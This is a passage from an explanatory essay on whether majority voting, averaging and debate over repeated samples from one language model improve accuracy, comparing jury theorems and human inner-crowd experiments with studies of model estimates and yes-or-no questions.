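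The effective number describes how much an average varies, but it doesn't determine how often a majority vote is right. Four independent votes at 60% accuracy, with a coin toss to break ties, would be right 65% of the time. The unlimited vote in the example also has an effective number of four, but it is right only 60% of the time. Liu's formulas imply that an unlimited vote on two-answer questions could score anywhere from 24% to 96% when single-sample accuracy is 60% and the correlation is 0.25.

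Both extremes come from questions on which the model is almost evenly split. Suppose the model is always right on 24% of questions, always wrong on 4%, and right just over half the time on the other 72%. A majority vote over enough answers gets all of that 72% right and scores 96%. If the model is instead right just under half the time on those questions, the vote gets them all wrong and scores 24%. The average accuracy and the correlation are almost identical in the two cases.

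Liu gives one limit that requires no answer key. On questions with two possible answers, a vote of three can't change overall accuracy by more than half the rate at which two samples disagree. If a single sample is correct with probability q, a vote of three changes accuracy on that question by q(1 − q)(2q − 1), which is at most q(1 − q) in size, while two samples disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). In one of Liu's tests, two answers from the small model Qwen2.5-7B at temperature 0.2 differed on about 0.6% of questions, so a vote of three could have moved its accuracy by at most about 0.3 percentage points in either direction. Anyone can run this check before drawing more samples, although it doesn't show whether voting would raise or lower accuracy.

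### When every juror sees the same evidence

*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) explains why adding jurors can't make even a careful jury infallible. Suppose the wind blows an innocent person's hair to a crime scene. Every juror who hears about the hair could reason sensibly and still vote to convict. Adding jurors doesn't help, because they hear the same misleading evidence.

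Such jurors aren't independent in Condorcet's sense, even if they never speak to each other. If you knew that a defendant was guilty and learned that the first ten jurors had all voted "not guilty", you would naturally infer that the evidence in court was badly misleading, and that the eleventh juror would probably vote "not guilty" too. Under Condorcet's premise, the first ten votes wouldn't help you predict the eleventh.

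In Dietrich and List's jury model, the defendant's guilt or innocence affects the votes only through the evidence that reaches the court. Once the evidence is fixed, the votes are independent. They also redefine a competent juror as one who, whatever the evidence, has a better than even chance of reaching the ideal verdict, which is the one a perfect reader of that evidence would give. They prove that as a jury of competent jurors grows, the majority becomes almost certain to reach the ideal verdict. Its probability of being correct therefore approaches the probability that the evidence isn't misleading.

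Suppose each juror reads the evidence correctly 70% of the time, and the evidence points the wrong way in 10% of cases. A single juror is right 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66% of the time. The majority vote of 11 jurors is right 84% of the time, and that of 101 jurors is right 90% of the time. Adding more jurors after that makes no difference.

The limit also applies to the confidence that a lopsided vote can justify. The next table gives the probability that the majority is right, assuming that guilt and innocence were equally likely before the trial.

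| Lead of the majority | Votes independent in Condorcet's sense | Shared evidence, misleading 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 votes | 84.5% | 77.6% |
| 4 votes | 96.7% | 87.4% |
| 10 votes | 99.98% | 90.0% |

If a court convicts only when the probability of guilt is above 95%, this jury can never justify a conviction. Dietrich and List observe that even a unanimous jury of ten million might not be enough to convict. Jurors who each had a separate piece of evidence would be in a much better position, because every extra juror would bring new information about the case.

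### One model as the jury

Samples from a single model closely resemble Dietrich and List's jury. The prompt and the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) are common causes of every sample. If the weights, prompt and settings are held fixed and each answer is drawn afresh, the samples are independent of each other. Sasahara and colleagues note that in this case the formulas for independent votes describe the samples exactly, which is rarely true of human juries or panels of different models.

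This independence doesn't remove the limit, because it holds only for a given model and prompt, and either can lead every sample astray. If the model's training data repeated a false rumour far more often than its correction, each sample may independently repeat the rumour. In the robot's dilemma, suppose the prompt omits the grandparent's history of serious falls. A hundred samples will all lack that fact, and their agreement on helping the child can't make up for it.

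Voting may help a model less than it helps the jury, because samples from one model share a way of reading the evidence as well as the evidence itself. Dietrich and List assume that each juror is more likely than not to read the evidence correctly, so the majority approaches the ideal verdict as the jury grows. But if a model systematically misreads a certain kind of argument, the majority of its samples approaches the misreading, even when the training data and prompt contain everything needed for the right answer. The accuracy of voting is then limited by the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is correct, which Bay and Yearick call the "modal ceiling". On yes-or-no questions, this ceiling could be well below the share of questions on which the available evidence supports the right answer.

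### Fallible but better than a small group

Dietrich and Spiekermann accept that large groups are fallible but argue that they are still better than small ones. They start from the difficulty of describing votes in a way that makes both of Condorcet's premises, independence and competence, plausible. Votes are independent only if we hold all their common causes fixed, including any misleading evidence. But nobody is reliable when the evidence is badly misleading, so voters are competent only if we average over many situations.

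They illustrate this with economic advisers who face equal numbers of easy and difficult problems, and who are right 99% of the time on the easy ones and 49% of the time on the difficult ones. A single adviser is right 74% of the time on average. The majority of a very large panel is right on almost all the easy problems and wrong on almost all the difficult ones, so its accuracy falls to about 50%. The government would do better to ask one adviser, even though each is competent on average.

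To rule out such cases, Dietrich and Spiekermann replace Condorcet's competence premise with a weaker one, which the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* calls "tendency to competence". For every amount ε, a voter's accuracy on a problem must be ½ + ε at least as often as it is ½ − ε. Voters may be right only 30% of the time on some problems, for example, as long as problems on which they are right 70% of the time are at least as common. If this premise holds and votes are independent once the common causes are fixed, the average accuracy of a majority never falls as the group grows. It approaches the share of easy problems, on which voters are right more than half the time, plus half the share of problems on which they are right exactly half the time. If 80% of problems are easy and voters do worse than chance on the rest, the majority's accuracy approaches 80%.

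The earlier example of 80% and 30% does not satisfy this premise. The model is right 30% of the time on two-fifths of questions, and there are no questions with 70% accuracy to balance them. If we make the model slightly worse, so that it is right 70% of the time on the easier questions, the premise holds. Accuracy then rises steadily from 54% with one sample to 58% with eleven, and approaches 60% as more are added. The original model is still more accurate at every finite number of votes, even though it fails the premise. In this example, failing the premise only means that the gains from voting eventually disappear, whereas for the economists it means that voting greatly reduces accuracy.

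Whether a language model meets the premise depends heavily on the questions it is asked. The premise is quite plausible for a broad range of everyday factual questions, most of which a good model will usually get right. It is much less plausible for questions chosen because they tempt people into a common mistake, since the model may have learned the same mistake. The result is also about an average over questions, so even if voting helps on questions of a general kind, it may not help on a particular difficult one.

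Dietrich and Spiekermann mention a theoretical argument against systematic incompetence. Voters who discovered that they were usually wrong could reverse all their judgments and become usually right. The argument is fair for voters who get feedback, but it helps little without an answer key, because nobody can discover which judgments to reverse. Reversing every answer wouldn't help in the 80% and 30% example either, since it would reduce accuracy from 60% to 40%.

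### How many samples a stable majority needs

The number of samples needed to identify the model's most common answer depends on how far it leads the second most common. At 55 to 45, the gap Δ is 0.10, and a vote of 11 samples picks the more common answer about 63% of the time, compared with about 84% for a vote of 101, as in the previous section. Two separate votes of 11 would agree 54% of the time, only slightly more often than two single samples, which agree 50.5% of the time. Two votes of 101 would agree 74% of the time.

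For two possible answers, the number of samples required is roughly

N ≈ z²(1 − Δ²) / Δ²,

where z is 1.64 for a 95% chance of finding the larger side and 2.33 for a 99% chance. At 55 to 45 this comes to about 270 samples for 95% and 540 for 99%. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number.

| True split | Samples needed to find the larger side 95% of the time |
|---|---|
| 70 to 30 | 15 |
| 60 to 40 | 65 |
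| 55 to 45 | 270 |
| 51 to 49 | 6,800 |

*Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) proves the same dependence on the gap for self-consistency in general. It shows that 2 ln(1/δ) / Δ² samples are enough to return the correct answer with probability at least 1 − δ, where Δ is the correct answer's lead over its closest rival. For a lead of 0.10 and a 5% chance of failure, this is about 600 samples. The bound is conservative, since about 270 samples would be enough if there were only two possible answers. It applies only if the correct answer is the model's most common one.

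Nobody knows the gap in advance, so any fixed number of samples will be too large for some questions and too small for others. *BARS* (2026) describes a method that draws samples one at a time within a budget and tries to identify the majority answer while keeping the error rate within a chosen limit. If it can't meet that limit, it reports this instead of returning an answer. Its guarantees cover only whether an answer is the majority answer, not whether it is correct. On a contested question, a report that the budget was too small may well be more useful than an answer, because it can show that the model is almost evenly split.

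## Does averaging repeated estimates help a person, and does it help a model?

### Asking the same person twice

When answers are numbers, researchers can average them instead of counting votes, so that errors in opposite directions cancel. The English scientist Francis Galton made the idea famous with guesses of an ox's weight from a competition at a livestock show in 1906. The mean of about 800 guesses was 1,197 pounds, one pound below the true weight (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018, *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*). Galton used guesses from many different people, known as an outer crowd. Psychologists have since tested whether averaging repeated guesses from one person, known as an inner crowd, has a similar effect. Their experiments are the closest human equivalent of drawing many samples from one model.

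Vul and Pashler (2008), in *Measuring the Crowd Within*, asked people eight questions whose answers were percentages, such as what share of the world's airports are in the United States. After finishing all eight, 255 participants unexpectedly had to give a second, different guess to each. Another 173 made their second guesses three weeks later. Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring the crowd within again*, repeated the experiment with 611 Belgian psychology students, after publicly registering their plan. The table gives the mean squared errors from both studies.

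| Experiment | First guess | Second guess | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no delay | 555 | 638 | 508 |
| Original, three weeks | 542 | 610 | 447 |
| Replication, no delay | 589 | 615 | 541 |
| Replication, three weeks | 517 | 589 | 467 |

The average was slightly more accurate than either guess every time. A squared error of 555 is a miss of about 23.6 percentage points, and 508 is a miss of about 22.5. Second guesses were worse than first guesses in all four groups, which suggests that participants hadn't looked up the answers between guesses. A worse second guess could still improve the average because part of its error differed from the first guess's error.

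It is less clear that waiting between guesses helps. In the original experiment, averaging reduced the squared error of the first guess by 95 when the guesses were three weeks apart and by 47 when there was no delay. In the replication, the reductions were 50 and 48. Carragher and Hancock (2026), in *Two Out of Three Ain’t Bad*, found no clear benefit from a delay either. They had 113 people decide three times, in one session, whether each of 80 pairs of photographs showed the same person. Accuracy was 81.8% in the first round and 84.0% when they averaged each person's three responses. Averaging responses from three different people gave 88.5%. Another 83 people did the task at weekly intervals, and averaging each person's responses gave 83.9%.

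Herzog and Hertwig (2009) tried to make the second guess different without a delay by telling people to "assume that your first estimate is off the mark", think of reasons why, decide whether it was too high or too low, and guess again. Fujisaki, Yang and Ueda (2023), in *On an effective and efficient method for exploiting the wisdom*, compared this instruction with simply repeating the question. On Vul and Pashler's eight questions, averaging lowered squared error by about 44 with the instruction and 16 without it. In a smaller experiment with twenty questions, the reductions were about 23 with the instruction and 42 without it. Neither difference is firm evidence, since the ranges of uncertainty overlap.

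Participants in the smaller experiment also gave a final answer after their two guesses. They were more confident in it than in their first guess, whichever method they had used. But the final answer was significantly more accurate only in the group whose second guess was an estimate of what people in general would say. Reconsidering an answer can therefore make people more confident in it without making it more accurate.

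### Many guesses from one person or one guess each from two

Two or three guesses are very few to average. Van Dolder and van den Assem obtained 1.2 million guesses from competitions that a Dutch casino chain ran from 2013 to 2015, in which many players entered several times. Visitors estimated the number of objects in a large transparent container shaped like a champagne glass, and the closest guess won or shared €100,000. The average of ten guesses from one player was about as accurate as the average of one guess each from 1.6 to 2.0 players, depending on the year. They estimated that averaging even an unlimited number of guesses from one player would only match averaging one guess each from 1.6 to 2.1 players.

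They explain this by splitting the error of a guess into three parts. One part is an overall bias, μ, which is the same for everybody. Another is the player's own bias, which affects all of that player's guesses. The rest is noise that changes from guess to guess. If A is the variance of the players' own biases and B is the variance of the noise, the average of N guesses from one player has an expected squared error of

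μ² + A + B/N.

Averaging reduces only the last term, as with the correlated judgments in the previous section. If the N guesses come from different players, their individual biases also partly cancel, and the error is μ² + A/N + B/N. No amount of averaging removes the overall bias in either case.

In the 2015 competition, for example, the geometric mean of all 407,622 entries was still 86% too high. (The geometric mean suits guesses that range over several powers of ten.) On a natural logarithmic scale, this error gives μ² of about 0.4. The casino data also suggest that A is about twice as large as B, so the next table uses A = 2 and B = 1.

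| Guesses averaged | Overall bias squared | Own bias | Noise | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.4 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.4 |
| Two from the same player | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.9 |
| Ten from the same player | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| One each from two players | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| One each from ten players | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

These round numbers are close to the real ones. The squared error in 2015 was 3.45 for players' first guesses and 2.96 for the average of their first two.

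Waiting did seem to help in the casinos. Averaging two guesses reduced squared error by 16–18% when a player entered both at once, and by about 30% when they were more than five weeks apart. Players chose their own timing, so those who came back weeks later may have differed in other ways. The two guesses also fell on opposite sides of the truth more often after a delay, in over 25% of cases compared with about 15%. Being on opposite sides matters especially when error is measured as distance from the truth, without squaring. If the true number is 20, guesses of 30 and 40 miss by 10 and 20, and their average misses by 15, the same as the two guesses' average miss. Guesses of 10 and 40 miss by the same amounts, but their average misses by only 5.

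### When practice removes the benefit

People who get better at a task may gain less from averaging their own guesses. Fiechter and Kornell (2021), in *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected*, showed people 50 to 100 asterisks for two seconds and asked how many there were. Each person saw every quantity ten times, in different arrangements. For 63 people without training, averaging their own guesses improved accuracy, and averaging guesses from different people improved it more.

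Another 62 people first did twelve practice rounds and learned the right answer after each. Training cut the squared error of their first guesses to about a fifth of untrained people's. Averaging a trained person's guesses didn't reliably improve accuracy because each person's guesses hardly varied, but averaging across different trained people still helped.

Fiechter and Kornell compare two sets of three guesses. The errors are 12, −14 and 3 in the first set and 0, −2 and 1 in the second. The average guess misses by a third of a unit in both sets, but averaging reduces the mean squared error from 116 to 0.1 in the first and from 1.7 to 0.1 in the second. This reduction always equals the variance of the guesses, so a large improvement may only mean that the individual guesses varied widely.

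Training reduced error more than averaging did. Based on the values that Fiechter and Kornell fitted to their data, one guess from an untrained person had a squared proportional error of about 0.14, and the average of ten had about 0.095. A single guess from a trained person had about 0.026. The training was only twelve practice rounds, however, so the result may not carry over to experts such as doctors or engineers.

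### Fifteen models and 529 estimation problems

In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) applied the same kind of decomposition to language models. They used Fermi problems, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate by combining rough figures. One example is how much coffee people drank during a certain conference in 2019. Fifteen open-weight models with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters gave 2.51 million answers to 529 such questions. Fortuna and Bertalanič averaged the answers on a logarithmic scale, in groups of two to thirty samples from the same model.

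In the casinos many people answered one question, but here one model answers many questions. The overall bias μ is therefore the model's average error across all the questions, and A measures how much its average error on each question varies between questions. A model can have no overall bias and still be badly wrong on every question. Suppose its three answers to one question are too high by 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and its three answers to another are too low by the same amounts. Averaging the answers to each question leaves the model a hundred times too high on one and a hundred times too low on the other, and reduces the mean squared error only from 4.03 to 4.00.

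Real models were close to this extreme. Shared error made up a median of 90.6% of the variance in the models' errors, so thirty samples were equivalent to only about 1.1 independent ones. Averaging thirty samples reduced the average error by a median of 1.7%, and by at most 5.4%, compared with a single answer.

To find out how much averaging could have helped, Fortuna and Bertalanič kept the size of every error but gave each one a random sign, so that a model was equally likely to overestimate or underestimate on any question. Averaging thirty samples would then have reduced the error by 74–79%. For gpt-oss-20b, the most accurate model, a single answer was wrong by 1.69 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 49. Averaging thirty answers reduced that factor to 40, but with random signs it would have fallen to about 2.6.

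For a given question and prompt, the samples were nearly independent draws around the wrong number, so they did not fail because they influenced each other. Fortuna and Bertalanič collected the answers in several runs, and for some models the prompt changed between runs. When they compared each error with the model's average on the same question in the same run, they found almost no correlation between the remaining errors of two teammates. Real teams also did about as well as teams assembled at random from all of a model's answers to the same question.

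Squared error should fall by about 9%, since noise made up over 9% of the variance and averaging thirty samples removes nearly all of it. The improvement was only 1.7% because Fortuna and Bertalanič scored unsquared distance from the truth, capped at five orders of magnitude, and averaging does little for that measure when all the answers miss on the same side. Many answers were also identical. Five of the models gave the same number at least three times in a team of five on at least half of the questions.

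All fifteen models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, as if drawn towards about a million. This tendency explained a median of only 17% of the shared error. Faulty answer keys also explained little of it. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5% of the questions because the models agreed with each other but not with the recorded answer. The models were right on the four flagged questions that the researchers could check independently. Removing all the flagged questions changed the typical error only slightly.

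Even knowing the true answers to other questions helped only a little. Fortuna and Bertalanič learned a correction from nine-tenths of the questions and applied it to the rest. It removed the overall bias but left the shared error on individual questions almost unchanged. For teams of thirty, the total reduction in error rose from 1.5% to 4.3%. Someone who finds that a model usually guesses too high can adjust for that, but the adjustment won't show which guesses are far too low.

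These results apply to fairly small models with their "thinking" modes switched off. The prompts also asked for the number before the reasoning, which probably made the answers more alike, because reasoning written after the number can't change it. Self-consistency normally has the model reason first, so the study may understate how much it can help on such problems. On 500 questions from a school science competition, with the same answer-first format, the median improvement was 1.0%.

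### Debate brings agreement without accuracy

After the models answered independently, Fortuna and Bertalanič twice let the members of each team see one another's answers and revise their own. The table shows the results for teams of five, in orders of magnitude. The spread is the typical range of the middle half of a team's answers, and the shared error is a standard deviation.

| | Before debate | After debate |
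|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers within a team | 0.211 | 0.014 |
| Shared error | 2.64 | 2.64 |
| Error of the team's average | 2.251 | 2.233 |

Debate removed 93% of the disagreement but almost none of the error. Averaging and debate together reduced error by 2.1% from a single answer's 2.281, using fifteen times the compute needed to generate one answer. Debate made the team more accurate for eight of the fifteen models and less accurate for four.

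Even this small gain may not have come from the exchange of views. In another version, each model saw only its own previous answer and revised it. The error fell by 0.029 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.021 when models saw their teammates' answers. The spread fell from 0.221 to 0.048 with teammates but rose to 0.427 without them. Seeing other answers evidently made the models agree, while the slight improvement came from having another try. A software fault had misreported some teammates' answers in 22.5% of the teams, but excluding those teams did not change the result.

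Without an answer key, a user can see only the spread of the answers. Suppose five samples rate how strongly the companion robot should favour the child over the grandparent, on a scale from 0 to 100. Their ratings range from 40 to 90 before a debate and from 68 to 72 after it. The family can't tell from the narrower range whether the ratings moved towards a better answer or merely towards one another, though they might well find it reassuring.

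### Large gains from taking the median

Chuang and colleagues reported much better results for sampling. They asked ten models fifteen questions about how many marbles, sweets or coins would fit in containers such as a measuring cup or a shot glass. Each model reasoned step by step at temperature 1, and the researchers took the median of thirty answers. They measured error as the distance from the true number divided by the true number.

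| Model | One answer at temperature zero | Median of thirty samples |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 1,593 | 26.6 |
| Llama 2 70B | 29.2 | 0.49 |
| GPT-3.5 | 16.8 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.80 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4 | 1.04 | 1.00 |

Several of these improvements are very large, and the median from Llama 2 70B was slightly more accurate than the median of a group of students, which scored 0.57. GPT-4 hardly improved. Its answers were consistently poor, given that a model that answered "zero" to every question would score exactly 1.00.

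The median helped most where models sometimes gave absurd answers. Asked how many marbles fill a one-cup measure, Mixtral 8x7B gave thirty different answers between 0 and 73,384. The median was 81, and the true number was 62. A majority vote could not choose an answer, because none occurred twice. Voting on numbers can also pick an odd answer that repeats. When Chuang and colleagues asked Mistral 7B to predict Tesla's quarterly revenue in billions of dollars, nine of thirty samples answered 0 on the grounds that nobody could know. The vote therefore chose 0, while the sample closest to the median predicted about 25.7, fairly near the true figure of 21.3.

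Taking the median does not remove an error that most samples share. In predictions of the 2024 US presidential election, the medians from Llama 2 7B implied 194 electoral votes for Donald Trump, who won 312. The other ways of combining the model's samples gave totals even further from the result. GPT-4's predictions of Kamala Harris's vote share in each state were no more accurate with thirty samples than with one.

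### Why the results differ

The strength of the models is part of the explanation. Weak models make more arithmetic slips and give more nonsensical answers, and errors of this kind differ between samples. Fortuna and Bertalanič put the same fifteen container questions to fourteen of their models. The median improvement from thirty samples was only 2.1%, but gpt-oss-20b was an exception and improved by 21.7%. Only about a fifth of the variance in its errors on these questions was shared. These figures are imprecise because there were so few questions, but the decomposition does predict a large gain for a model with unusually varied answers.

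Model strength can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.1 8B took part in both studies. Chuang and colleagues found that taking the median of its estimates cut its error from 2.80 to 0.81, but in Fortuna and Bertalanič's test the same model gained only about 9% of the improvement that unbiased samples would have brought. The two studies used different temperatures and prompts, and only Chuang and colleagues had the model reason before answering.

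They also scored errors differently. If the true count is 62, an answer of 73,384 has an error of about 1,183 on Chuang and colleagues' scale, but only about 3.1 on a scale of orders of magnitude. Discarding one such answer can greatly change the average error on the first scale and barely change it on the second. Both scales are valid, but they suit different purposes. Someone who has to buy the marbles would care a great deal about avoiding the absurd answer, while someone who wants a good estimate would care more about the typical one.

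Raising the temperature alone does not seem to make a team's average more accurate. When Fortuna and Bertalanič raised it from 0.4 to 1.0 for four models, the typical spread within a team of ten rose from 0.10 to 0.44 orders of magnitude, but the team's error changed by about 1% at most. The extra randomness mostly added noise, which averaging then removed. Comparing a team with one of its noisy members can therefore make sampling look more useful than it is. It is fairer to compare the team with the best single answer the user could have obtained.

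Estimates from photographs gave a similar result. In *Wisdom of the Machines*, Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues (2026) asked three models to estimate the weights of people and small objects. They drew 75 answers per model for each picture, at five temperatures, and told the models to output only a number. Sampling one model repeatedly brought little improvement and no statistically significant benefit. The median of one answer from each model was more accurate than 68% of individual guesses, but this advantage came from combining different models.

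Giving the models more information sometimes helped far more than drawing more samples. In a third task, Talebirad and colleagues asked the same models to estimate product prices from photographs. Adding the product's title cut the average relative error of the three-model median from 88% to 45%. A title can correct a mistake about what the product is, which every sample might otherwise share. Adding a person's height or an object's dimensions did not significantly improve the estimates, perhaps because body build and material were the main sources of uncertainty.

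### Several estimates in one reply

Asking a model for several estimates in one reply takes less compute than asking the question several times. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested this approach on recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. In one format, the model gave five estimates with a weight for each, and Jhang calculated the weighted average. One question described a keen birdwatcher called Tomasz and asked how likely it was that he drove a long-haul truck and belonged to a birdwatching club. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 2% when asked for one estimate. When asked for five, it gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with a weighted average of 1.925%.

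As Jhang notes, these five numbers are not independent samples. The model writes each one with the earlier ones in its context, and the even spacing around 2% suggests that it may have been describing a range around one estimate instead of estimating five times. The format did not generally improve accuracy. Of 45 preregistered tests, 11 confirmed the predicted direction, and the only effect above Jhang's threshold for a meaningful size was an increase in error on gpt-oss-120b.

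A later experiment separated the effect of asking for weights from the effect of using them. Asking a model for weights along with its estimates raised three measures of error by 2 to 4 percentage points, compared with asking only for several estimates. Once a model had supplied the weights, using them instead of a plain average changed the errors by less than 0.1 points. The request itself evidently altered the estimates, so a user can't assume that asking for more detail leaves the model's judgment unchanged.

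### Which human experiment sampling resembles

Asking a model for five estimates in one reply is similar to Vul and Pashler's immediate condition, in which people had to give a different guess soon after the first. Having a model revise its own answer is closer to Herzog and Hertwig's method, although Fortuna and Bertalanič told the models to look for a specific mistake and otherwise keep their estimate. Ordinary repeated sampling is most like Fujisaki and colleagues' comparison condition, in which participants answered again without seeing their first guess or getting new instructions.

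Sampling goes further than a three-week delay in one respect, because a model has no memory of its earlier samples. *Harnessing the wisdom of the inner crowd* (Herzog and Hertwig, 2014) describes the inner crowd as an average of "nonredundant" estimates, and forgetting is one way for a person to produce them. But after three weeks a person may also have read something relevant, noticed a different comparison or started from another memory. If a model's weights and prompt are the same, a sample drawn three weeks later comes from the same distribution as one drawn now.

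The models in the Fermi study had results most like those of Fiechter and Kornell's trained judges, whose repeated guesses varied too little for averaging to help. The judges were consistent because feedback had brought their guesses close to the truth, whereas the models were consistent even though a single answer was wrong by more than a factor of 100 on 30% to 63% of the questions.

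## Does voting make answers more accurate when nothing checks them?

### Five models and 335 yes-or-no questions

Averaging did little for most models' estimates because the samples shared most of their error. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues looked for the same problem in votes. They put 335 yes-or-no questions to five open-weight models from the Gemma, gpt-oss and Qwen families, with 4 billion to 235 billion parameters. For each question they drew 25 samples at temperature 0.7 and 25 at temperature 1. They combined the samples by five rules and scored the results against recorded answers.

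A hundred of the questions came from BoolQ, which covers general facts, and another hundred came from Com2Sense, which tests whether a model can tell if a short everyday scenario makes sense. Another 35 came from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. The remaining hundred were forecasts of events that happened after the models' training data ended. The table shows the average of the models' scores at temperature 1.

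| Questions | One sample | Majority vote | Most confident sample | Vote weighted by confidence | Vote weighted by predicted popularity | Surprisingly popular answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 72.0% | 73.6% | 71.8% | 73.8% | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Forecasts | 50.7% | 50.1% | 52.5% | 50.5% | 49.1% | 50.5% |
| Expert exam | 19.7% | 18.9% | 15.6% | 15.6% | 18.8% | 19.3% |
| Everyday scenarios | 63.7% | 46.4% | 48.1% | 46.1% | 44.2% | 49.7% |

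No rule beat a single sample on all four sets. Outside the bottom row, which has problems of its own, most of the differences are too small to interpret. With a hundred questions, the 95% confidence interval for one model's vote was typically 16 to 20 percentage points wide, and on the exam a single question was worth almost three points. The study could easily have missed a gain of a few points, so it is good evidence against a large benefit but not a small one. *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, the version that appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, sensibly concludes that asking many models, or one model many times, "usually" doesn't make answers more truthful.

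### Weighting votes by confidence

An ordinary vote counts every sample equally, regardless of confidence. In a confidence-weighted vote, each sample includes an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, and the answer with the highest total confidence wins. If three samples answer "yes" with a confidence of 60 each and two answer "no" with a confidence of 95 each, "no" wins by 190 to 180. A simpler rule returns the answer from the sample with the highest confidence.

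Neither rule helped consistently. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that stated confidence was only weakly related to accuracy, and about as closely related to how many samples agreed. Weighting by confidence therefore tends to strengthen the answer that is already ahead. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* found much the same in a larger test of seven confidence-weighted methods on eight models and five benchmarks. After correction for the number of comparisons, none of the 280 combinations significantly beat a plain majority vote. The weights almost never changed the winner, and when they did, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time.

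A model's confidence can help predict whether its answers are correct and still be useless for voting. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna recorded how strongly the small model Qwen2.5-7B preferred its chosen option over the best alternative as it answered hard science questions. The preference was stronger than about 22,000 to 1 in 82% of correct samples and 76% of wrong ones. But the difference disappeared when Bahuguna compared correct and wrong samples on the same question.

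Weighting votes by confidence can change the winner only if confidence differs between samples on the same question. Suppose a model is 90% confident in every sample on an easy question and 60% confident in every sample on a hard one. Its confidence shows which question is harder, but all the votes on each question have equal weight, so the winner stays the same. In Bahuguna's data, even in samples that disagreed with the majority, the model typically favored the sample's own answer by more than 700 million to 1. Bahuguna infers that the model had usually settled on an answer during its reasoning and then simply wrote the matching letter.

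### The surprisingly popular answer

Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed an alternative to majority voting for human crowds in 2017. Each person answers the question and predicts how many others will give each answer. The rule picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted, even if another answer got more votes.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues explain the rule with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. (The capital is Harrisburg.) Suppose that 80% of people wrongly say yes and expect 95% of the crowd to agree. The other 20% know the answer but realise that most people don't, so they expect 80% to say yes. The average prediction for "yes" is

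0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80% = 92%.

Only 80% say yes, less than predicted. "No" gets 20% when the crowd predicted 8%, so the rule correctly chooses "no". The rule works because the people who know the answer also know that they are in a minority.

Samples from one model all come from the same weights, so they don't divide into informed and uninformed groups as people can, and a sample that disagrees with the rest may do so only by chance. The surprisingly popular rule is also likely to return the majority answer when a model is consistent. If 24 of 25 samples say yes and the model predicted that 80% would, "yes" is both the majority answer and the surprisingly popular one. This overlap probably explains why the two rules' average scores differed by less than half a point on three of the four sets.

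The paper contradicts itself about the expert exam. It reports in an appendix that the surprisingly popular rule brought large gains, but the rule's recorded scores range from 8% to 29% across the five models and average slightly below a single sample. In the main text, it concludes that surprise can point away from the truth, because choosing the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer would have been right 80% of the time. But reversing the majority vote would have scored 81%. Every rule was wrong on about four-fifths of these questions, so the 80% is weak evidence about surprise in particular.

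### What the polling test could detect

The exam was a harsh test because its makers rejected questions that leading models could already answer. Models scored far below the 50% that guessing would give, as one might expect from questions selected this way. A majority vote can't do well when the most common answer is usually wrong. The result is a useful warning about questions that mislead models, but it doesn't show how voting performs on questions in general.

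On the forecasts, by contrast, single samples were right about half the time, so the models seem to have had almost no useful information about the outcomes. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues argue that voting should have succeeded here if it could draw out hidden expertise. But the models may have had no expertise to draw out, in which case no way of counting the samples could have helped.

The result for everyday scenarios is hard to believe. Three of the four models tested on them lost more than 20 points of accuracy with voting. Accuracy for gpt-oss-20b fell from 62.5% with one sample to 38.9% with a majority vote. Even if every sample was right on the questions that the vote got right, about 39% of the samples must have been right on the questions it got wrong. With 25 samples, a vote that close would go the other way about one time in eight. Yet the majority answer on this set changed between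 the two temperatures in only 1.5% of cases. A fault in recording or scoring the answers seems more likely than a loss this large from voting, so this row is weak evidence that voting lowers accuracy.

Across all four sets, the majority answer changed between temperatures in 2.9% of cases. This rate shows that the models clearly favored one answer on most questions, and it would be the same whether or not the samples influenced one another. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues take it as a sign that extra randomness doesn't make samples independent, but independent samples can also produce very stable majorities. If each sample has an 80% chance of being yes, independently of the rest, two majority votes of 25 samples each will disagree less than once in a thousand times.

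The prompts may matter more than any of this. They included the instruction "Answer with just YES or NO", so the replies contained no written reasoning. Without it, a majority vote over many samples mostly gives the same answer the model would give at temperature zero. Some of these models can reason before they reply, but the paper doesn't report whether they did.

The results for general facts fit this explanation fairly well. Voting raised gpt-oss-20b's accuracy by 5.9 points, while the other four models changed by between −0.1 and 2.2 points. Its majority answers also changed most often between temperatures, in 9% of cases on these questions, which suggests that its samples varied more. The theory predicts a larger gain for a model with more sampling noise to remove, but one model on a hundred questions can't establish the pattern.

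### Voting on mathematics without a verifier

Wang and colleagues raised scores on grade-school math problems just by counting answers, and used the answer key only afterwards to measure the improvement. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues argue that voting succeeds in mathematics because a verifier, a separate check such as a program that tests a proposed solution, can filter out wrong answers. That explanation doesn't fit self-consistency, which uses no verifier.

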